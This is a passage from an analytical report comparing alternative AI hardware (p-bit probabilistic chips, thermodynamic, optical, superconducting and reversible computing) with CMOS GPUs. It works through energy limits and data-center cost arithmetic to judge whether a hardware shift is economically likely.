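| 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 1 | 0 | 5% |

A large network works the same way, and training adjusts its connections until the likely patterns resemble, for example, real images. A Gibbs update redraws one p-bit at random, with odds set by its neighbors. *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (2026) treats the Gibbs update as the chip's only instruction. The program fixes some p-bits to represent the input and lets the others settle. The settled values are a random sample of the outputs that fit that input. Chaining several such steps gives more complicated distributions than the hardware could produce in one step.

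*Generative thermodynamic computing* (2025) applies the idea to diffusion models, which generate images by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps, ordinarily with a neural network. In the simulated design, coupled circuits drift from noise toward a structured pattern by their own motion, and the connections between them store what was learned in training.

A probabilistic network in equilibrium at a fixed temperature can keep changing state forever without releasing any heat on average, so drawing samples has no minimum energy. Landauer's bound applies when the computer copies a sample to use it, because it must eventually erase the copy, which takes at least kT ln 2 per random bit. Setting new inputs quickly also takes work. Present p-bits use far more energy than either limit because they are CMOS circuits that draw current all the time.

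### Measured and simulated results for probabilistic chips

The largest claimed savings come from simulations. *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* cites simulations in which p-bit hardware performs AI tasks using a ten-thousandth or a millionth of a GPU's energy. The paper's own demonstrations all run in software, using a model of the device.

Extropic, a US startup, makes chips of this kind from ordinary transistors running below their threshold voltage, where currents are tiny and noise is comparatively large. In 2025 the company reported that its random-bit circuit used about 350 aJ per bit in laboratory measurements, or 120,000 times Landauer's bound. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) describes a family of models for its newer Z1 chip that resemble transformers, the networks behind most language models. It gives an energy advantage over GPUs of more than 100 times, but presents the work as a study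 of how Z1 could be used, which suggests the figure is a projection rather than a measurement on a running system.

The numbers allow a rough check. The Z1T models use averages of many random bits in place of exact numbers. The average of n independent random bits has an error of about 0.5/√n, so matching a step of 1/2^b takes n = 4^b/4 samples. Each p-bit in Z1 has 16 connections, and one update combines the values from all of them. If each update takes 350 aJ, the energy per connection is:

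- 4 bits: 64 samples × 350 aJ ÷ 16 ≈ 1.4 fJ, against 100 to 130 fJ for an FP4 multiply-and-add on Rubin
- 8 bits: 16,384 samples × 350 aJ ÷ 16 ≈ 360 fJ, against 200 to 260 fJ for FP8 on Rubin

P-bits could therefore conceivably use about 100 times less energy at 4 bits, but the saving disappears at 8 bits. The estimate favors p-bits because it leaves out the circuits that apply the connections and assumes successive samples are independent.

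Extropic also plans to pair Z1 with GPUs, which would still do the large matrix multiplications. If Z1 took over the computations that use half of a workload's energy and did them with 100 times less, the total would fall by a factor of about 2. If those computations used 90% of the energy, the factor would be about 9. In July 2026 Extropic (2026) announced a $75 million letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce to scale up the technology and manufacture it in the United States. The letter shows government interest but is not evidence of efficiency.

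Normal Computing, another US startup, built a device that computes with continuously varying voltages instead of bits. *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (2023) describes a circuit board with eight connected electrical oscillators. Random voltage noise makes the oscillators fluctuate, and the connections determine how their fluctuations are correlated. The board drew samples from bell-curve distributions and inverted small matrices.

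The energy advantage is calculated for larger versions of the device. Sampling from a distribution with d variables takes a number of steps proportional to d³ on a GPU, while the analog device's predicted time is proportional to d². Doubling d would therefore multiply the GPU's time by eight and the device's by four. Under this model, the device uses less energy at every size, though the GPU is faster for small problems. According to the paper, only larger hardware can prove the advantage. Normal Computing announced in August 2025 that it had sent its first chip, CN101, to be manufactured.

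### The substrates side by side

The energies below are for the devices themselves unless the table says otherwise.

| Hardware | Energy it cuts | Landauer's bound | What the rest of the system adds | Measured | Calculated or simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting logic | Long wires; switching, if gradual | Applies, at the 300 K value once cooling counts | Refrigerator using 250 to 5,000 W per watt; links to warm memory | 24 kT per junction at 4.2 K in an 8-bit adder | About 0.35 aJ per junction with a large helium plant |
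| Vortex memory bit | Writing to cold memory | Applies | The same refrigerator; circuits to write and read | 4 times the 4.2 K bound per sine-wave cycle | 5 times the 4.2 K bound per erasure |
| Magnetic memory | Leakage and refresh | Applies; reached only in slow tests | Resistance of the wires that write the bit | 0.4 pJ per write in 270 ps | 3 pJ in about 270 ps with shaped fields |
| Optical links | Moving data over long distances | No minimum for moving a bit; about 2.2 aJ to detect one | Lasers, modulators and receivers | 5.6 pJ per bit, by NVIDIA's figures | |
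| Optical multiplication | Arithmetic and nearby data movement | No minimum in the light; applies to the digital output | Converters; loading new weights | 1.2 pJ per 16-bit operation, whole processor | 2 fJ per multiply-and-add for converters, with 1,000 rows and columns |
| Analog in-memory computing | Moving weights | Applies to the digital output | Converters, device errors, low capacity | 0.10 to 0.40 pJ per operation | |
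| Probabilistic chips | Producing random samples | No minimum for sampling; applies when clearing copies | Averaging; GPUs for the remaining work | About 350 aJ per random bit | 100 to a million times less energy than GPUs |

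## Deciding whether the gap is large enough to change the hardware AI runs on

AI companies will replace conventional CMOS only if something else does the same work for less money, and CMOS will probably keep improving into the 2030s. Electricity makes up only about 7% of the cost of a large AI data center, so a more efficient chip saves its owner little money, though it is worth more if the owner can't get more power.

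### How long the improvement can last

If efficiency grows by a fixed fraction g each year, an N-fold improvement takes ln N ÷ ln(1 + g) years. At the 40% a year that Epoch AI reported in 2024, a 200-fold improvement takes:

ln 200 ÷ ln 1.4 = 5.30 ÷ 0.336 ≈ 15.7 years

The newest figure is less clear. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives both 40% annual growth in efficiency and a doubling time of about 2.7 years, but growth of 40% a year would double efficiency in 2.1 years, and doubling in 2.7 years means 29% a year. The lower rate better fits the page's own example, in which NVIDIA's B200 from 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020, a gain of 32% a year. Rubin's gain over the H100 in FP8 also works out at 28 to 36% a year.

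| Improvement left | Starting from | Years at 40% | Years at 29% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 times (planned transistors and wires) | Rubin, 2026 | 7.6 | 10 |
| 50 times (low end of Ho and colleagues' range) | H100, 2022 | 11.6 | 15 |
| 200 times (their central estimate) | H100, 2022 | 15.7 | 21 |
| 1,000 times (high end) | H100, 2022 | 20.5 | 27 |

By this arithmetic, CMOS reaches its limit between about 2034 and 2049.

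The rate may well drop before then. Shorter number formats account for much of the recent progress, and Epoch AI judges that chip designers had captured most of the easy gains from these by 2025. The improvement from the H100 to Rubin is more than 80% a year when the H100 runs in FP16 and Rubin in FP4, but only 5 to 12% a year when both run in FP16.

Transistors are also contributing less. In the supercomputer comparison by Frank and Edwards, better transistors and better system design each added about 24% a year. The roadmap's twofold gain for transistors is only about 6% a year. If system design kept improving at 24% a year, the total would be 31%. If design gains fell by half, the total would be about 19%, and a 200-fold improvement would take 31 years.

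Growth in supercomputer speed has slowed before, from about 460-fold per decade until 2013 to about 28-fold per decade since. Frank and Edwards think this was a delayed effect of clock speeds leveling off around 2005, because designers compensated with other methods for a few years until those ran out.

If progress slowed, CMOS would reach its physical limit later, but it would also be easier to overtake. A new kind of chip that takes ten years to develop has to beat the GPUs on sale when it is finished. Those GPUs would be 29 times as efficient as today's if efficiency improved 40% a year, and about 6 times as efficient if it improved 19% a year.

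### What electricity costs next to the hardware

In 2023, Ho and colleagues compared the price of an H100, $30,000, with the cost of running it at 700 watts for five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour:

0.7 kW × 8,766 hours × 5 × $0.10 ≈ $3,070

Electricity cost about a tenth as much as the chip. The chip's price has since fallen slightly, to $26,000 in 2025 according to Epoch AI, but operators pay for more than the chip.

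Epoch AI has modeled a whole site with one gigawatt of NVIDIA GB200 servers. The site uses 71% of its capacity on average, spends another 14% on cooling and other losses, and pays 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour:

10⁶ kW × 8,760 hours × 0.71 × 1.14 × $0.0834 ≈ $590 million a year

The total cost, including servers, buildings, staff and financing, is $8.5 billion a year, so electricity accounts for 7%. theCUBE Research quotes the same share. Replacing the servers every three years would raise the total to about $13 billion and cut electricity's share to 4.5%. Keeping them for seven years would lower the total to $7 billion and raise the share to 8.4%.

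Everything except electricity therefore costs about $7.9 billion a year. A chip that halved the electricity bill would save $295 million a year, but the operator would save nothing overall if the chip raised the other costs by more than 3.7%.

This changes little with larger machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading AI supercomputer in 2030 will need 9 gigawatts of power and $200 billion of hardware. In Epoch AI's model, wear and financing cost 24% of the price of servers each year, which would be $48 billion. At the same electricity price and 71% use, the power would cost about $4.7 billion a year, about a tenth as much.

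### Running reversible chips slowly

An adiabatic chip run at half speed uses about half as much energy per operation. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) explains that because AI calculations are split across many processors, an operator could run each one slowly and add more of them to make up for the lost speed.

This saves energy, but the extra chips cost money. Suppose a job costs H in hardware and E in electricity at normal speed, and the operator runs the chips s times slower:

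1. Each operation uses 1/s as much energy, so electricity costs E/s.
2. Each chip does 1/s as much work, so the job needs s times as many chips, which cost s × H.
3. The total is s × H + E/s.

Slowing down further adds hardware cost at a rate of H and saves electricity cost at a rate of E/s². The total cost is lowest when these rates are equal, at s = √(E/H). If electricity costs less than hardware, the best s is below 1, so any slowdown raises the total cost.

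With Epoch AI's figures, E/H is 0.59 ÷ 7.9 ≈ 0.075, and the best s is 0.27. Running the chips at half speed would save $295 million a year in electricity but add $7.9 billion in hardware costs.

| Electricity cost ÷ hardware cost | Best slowdown | Total at normal speed | Total at best speed | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 (now) | none | 1.075 H | 1.075 H | 0 |
| 1 | none | 2 H | 2 H | 0 |
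| 4 | 2 times | 5 H | 4 H | 20% |
| 25 | 5 times | 26 H | 10 H | 62% |
| 100 | 10 times | 101 H | 20 H | 80% |

The model favors reversible chips by assuming that they cost no more to make than ordinary ones and that all of a site's electricity goes into adiabatic circuits.

Reversible logic could also save some energy at ordinary clock speeds. If it cut the whole electricity bill tenfold without slowing down, the operator would save $530 million a year, enough to cover a 6.7% increase in other costs. Uncomputing roughly doubles the number of gate operations, so the extra hardware would probably cost more than that.

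Electricity would have to cost about $1.12 per kilowatt-hour, 13 times Epoch AI's figure, to match the other costs. Cheaper hardware would also bring the two closer. Ho and colleagues note that electricity is becoming comparable to the cost of making a chip before the seller's markup, so a company that designs its own chips faces a higher ratio of electricity to other costs. In Epoch AI's price data, Google's TPU v6e, priced at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, gives 3.3 times as much computing per dollar as NVIDIA's GB200. If all the other costs of a site fell by that factor, E/H would rise to 0.25, which is still too low to make slowing the chips down worthwhile.

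The ratio of electricity to other costs has been steady because energy efficiency and computing per dollar have improved at about the same rate. It would rise if efficiency improved by only 6% a year, as the roadmap projects for transistors, while computing per dollar kept growing at 32 to 49% a year, the range of Epoch AI's estimates. Electricity would then catch up with the other costs in 8 to 12 years. After another 4 to 6 years it would reach four times those costs, the point where slowing down saves a fifth. This scenario may be too favorable to reversible chips, since many changes that made chips cheaper per operation also made them more efficient.

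### Sites that can't get more power

The calculation changes if a site can't buy more electricity at any price, because doubling the operations it gets from each joule then doubles its output. An episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast puts the price of renting a gigawatt of computing at $10 to $13 billion a year. A one-gigawatt site that doubled its output could earn another $10 to $13 billion, for at most $7.9 billion in additional hardware and other costs. The gain of $2.1 to $5.1 billion is 7 to 17 times the $295 million that the same site would save by halving its electricity bill.

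Slowing adiabatic chips down is still a poor way to get that gain. A chip running s times slower draws 1/s² as much power, because it does fewer operations and uses less energy for each. The site can hold s² times as many chips, and its output rises s-fold. With R as the yearly rent at normal speed, the profit is:

s × R − s² × H − E

This is highest at s = R/(2H). Slowing down therefore pays only if the rent exceeds $15.8 billion a year, twice the cost of the hardware, because doubling the output takes four times as many chips. The real threshold is somewhat lower, since the cost of buildings and substations depends on power, not on the number of chips. If they make up a quarter of the $7.9 billion, the threshold is $11.9 billion, which is within the present range of rents. But even at a rent of $13 billion, the best choice would be to slow the chips by about 10%, for an extra profit of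 roughly $50 million a year, so scarce power mainly raises the value of chips that save energy at full speed.

The rest of the data center limits how much any new chip can help. Epoch AI estimates that GPUs draw only about 40% of a site's power at peak. Each watt for the GPU comes with 0.53 watts for the rest of the server, and the servers together need another 14% for switches and other equipment. Cooling and power losses then multiply everything by 1.4:

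1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 ≈ 2.44 watts for each GPU watt

| Change to the accelerator | Site power per original GPU watt | Accelerators the site can hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.44 W | 1 |
| Arithmetic uses no energy (62% of chip power) | 1.57 W | 1.6 times as many |
| Whole accelerator uses a tenth of the energy | 1.18 W | 2.1 times as many |
| Whole accelerator uses no energy | 1.04 W | 2.3 times as many |

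The 62% comes from the earlier estimate for an H100 with its arithmetic and memory running at full speed. A reversible processor that left memory and networking unchanged would increase a site's output by a factor of at most about 1.6.

### Whether power is the real limit

Industry leaders often describe power as the main limit on AI. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* reports that NVIDIA's Jensen Huang calls AI a power-limited industry and that Google's Sundar Pichai agrees. OpenAI's Sam Altman, asked what would do most to speed up the supply of computing, answered "Electrons." The article attributes the problem to AI companies planning over much shorter periods than the builders of power lines and power plants.

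Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, expects the power supply to catch up with demand from AI. Operators who can afford the chips can also afford to pay more for power, and xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days. If data centers partly shut down at peak times, cutting their yearly consumption by 0.25%, the US grid could supply another 76 gigawatts, though this would be technically difficult. A single training run may need 10 gigawatts by 2030, more than the roughly 7 that the largest US power plant can generate, but a company could spread the run over several sites.

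Litowitz and colleagues argue that hardware, not energy, was the limit in 2024, but the comparison they use doesn't support this. They calculate that AI's electricity use would have been enough for 44,500 tokens per person per day, while people used only about 125. The 65 terawatt-hours behind the 44,500 figure is electricity that AI systems actually consumed, so it can't have been spare. The mismatch more likely means that the estimate of tokens used, or of energy per token, is far too low.

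The cost figures favor Ostrovsky's view. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of a site by only 7%, so operators could afford to pay much more to outbid other users or build their own plants. A shortage lasting a few years, until new power lines and plants are ready, would mostly help whoever sells the most efficient GPU, since no alternative accelerator is close to production at the scale needed.

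### Arguments for a change of hardware

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate the room for improvement for Forethought, a research organization. They put it at about two orders of magnitude within the current type of chip, using the 200-fold estimate by Ho and colleagues. For chips that approach Landauer's bound, they put it at about six:

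1. One joule can pay for about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures.
2. An FP8 operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it erases 8 bits plus a few for intermediate results, or about 10.
3. The limit is therefore about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule.
4. Present chips manage about 10¹³, which leaves a factor of 3 million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

At 40% a year, that would take 44 years. Reversible computing could in principle go further.

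The six orders of magnitude are a physical limit on efficiency gains, and a machine that erases its intermediate results in the ordinary way would fall well short of it. An FP8 multiplication done gate by gate loses roughly 120 bits, four times as many as FP4. A capacitor that switches abruptly and fails once in 10¹⁵ times uses about 91 times Landauer's bound for each bit. Each operation would then take about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ J, excluding wires, which leaves room for a gain of about 3.5 orders of magnitude. The rest would require a different kind of memory bit and much gentler control of it. Davidson and colleagues call their estimates rough and leave out economic and regulatory obstacles.

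Frank argues that only reversible logic can avoid a stall, a claim he made in the title of a 2017 talk, *Why Reversible Computing is the Only Long-Term Path for Sustained Affordable Performance Growth*. In a later online discussion, posting as mikepfrank, he predicted that conventional chips would stop improving within about a decade and that nearly all digital computing would have to be reversible within two decades. His reason is that thermal noise limits ordinary logic signals.

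Frank and Edwards also calculated that reversible adiabatic circuits, built with 2022 transistors at their normal voltage, could do up to 21 times as much switching as conventional circuits on the same power. They reach that maximum at 0.18 watts per square centimeter, so a chip the size of an H100 would draw about 1.5 watts instead of 700. Matching the switching of one conventional chip at full power would take about 22 such chips. That many chips would cost far too much at present prices, so Frank's case depends on the price of silicon falling much faster than the price of energy.

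An older talk from IBM's Watson Research Center, *Prospects for Computing Beyond CMOS*, falls between Frank's position and the skeptics'. It agrees that much faster processors will need circuits that recover their energy, but calls for a new device designed for the purpose, because studies in the mid-1990s found that such circuits had no advantage over ordinary low-power ones when both used CMOS transistors. Frank would reply that most early designs broke the rules of adiabatic switching. His own simulations of stricter designs show much larger savings, though nobody has yet shown savings on that scale in a complete chip.

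### Arguments for staying with CMOS

Splitting Infinity's *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* gives the skeptical case. Many companies have tried to replace CMOS, and none has succeeded despite the enormous reward. Analog circuits suffer from noise and manufacturing variation, optical parts are 10 to 100 times larger than transistors, and reversible circuits are complicated. It estimates that energy makes up 5 to 10% of data center costs and suggests that reversible computing makes more sense in space, where energy is expensive and heat is hard to get rid of. It presents all these views as uncertain and considers optics the most promising alternative.

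The cost argument is the stronger part, since it agrees with Epoch AI's model. The record of failure is weaker evidence, because those companies were competing with a technology that was improving exponentially. Frank told Quanta Magazine that industry had no interest in reversible chips in the early 2000s for that reason. If CMOS stalls, a rival will no longer have to keep up with its improvements but will still have to match decades of investment in factories and software.

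Other people expect cheaper improvements to come first, from better models and better system design. The investor Tunguz cites a 5.3-fold rise in the useful work per watt of AI models running on local computers, a 3.1-fold gain from better models multiplied by a 1.7-fold gain from better chips. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* claims that the company's GB300 racks running recent open models deliver up to 25 times the performance per watt of the H100's generation. This is the seller's best case, but it so far exceeds the gain in energy per operation that most of it must come from memory, networking and software. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* shows a smaller effect in the same direction, with the capacity to run AI agents growing 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

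Davidson and colleagues estimate that software has about 13 orders of magnitude of room for improvement, far more than chips have. They assume that training a future model, GPT-6 in their example, takes 10²⁹ operations, while a human's lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴. That difference is five orders of magnitude, and they add four to twelve more for better data and algorithms than the brain has. Their estimate is much less certain than the physics of chips, because nobody knows whether an operation in a computer does as much as one in a brain.

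These improvements don't rule out a new kind of chip, and a better algorithm could make that chip cheaper to run too. But they need no new factories, and they reduce what is lost by waiting to change the hardware.

### Rising demand

More efficient chips have not reduced AI's total electricity use. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If each chip's efficiency improves by 29 to 40% a year, the power needed by newly sold chips still grows 1.8- to 1.9-fold a year. A sudden tenfold improvement in efficiency would offset only about four years of that growth.

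Greater efficiency may have caused some of the growth. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that better steam engines increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worthwhile in more industries. Litowitz and colleagues apply this to AI, reporting that the price of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark fell from $60 to $0.06 per million tokens between 2021 and 2024, and that cheaper models from the Chinese company DeepSeek increased demand. In their examples, use rose as prices fell, but better models also attracted users, so it's unclear how much of the rise came from lower prices.

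Rising demand is a good reason to doubt that new hardware would lower electricity use, but it gives little reason to expect companies to keep CMOS. If customers will buy all the computing a site can produce, an operator with limited power gains more from an efficient chip than it would if demand were fixed.

### What would count as a sign of a shift

The clearest sign would be a complete alternative accelerator that runs a widely used AI model at a lower total cost than a current GPU, with the same quality of answers and the same response time. The comparison has to include memory, converters, power supply and any refrigeration:

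cost per token = (yearly cost of hardware and site + yearly cost of electricity) ÷ tokens per year

If the new accelerator matches a GPU's speed and uses a tenth of its energy, the site's electricity use falls by 52%, based on the overhead figures above. This saves about $305 million a year per gigawatt, but a 3.9% increase in the site's other costs would cancel the saving. At a site that can't get more power, the operator can install 2.1 times as many of the new accelerators as GPUs and earn rent on all of them. At rents of $10 to $13 billion, the operator is still better off if the hardware costs 14 to 33% more per unit of computing. The first buyers would therefore probably be companies whose sites are short of power.

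No alternative has come close to passing this test. Science News reported an energy saving of roughly 30% for Vaire's Ice River, but that was for a small test circuit, and Lightmatter's photonic processor used more energy per operation than an H100. A repeat order from a large operator would be stronger evidence than another energy figure for a single device, because the operator would already have paid the full cost once.

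The change could also come piece by piece. Splitting Infinity notes that several optical computing startups have switched to making optical links for ordinary data centers. These links already save energy between racks, and an operator can install them without replacing the processors or rewriting the software.
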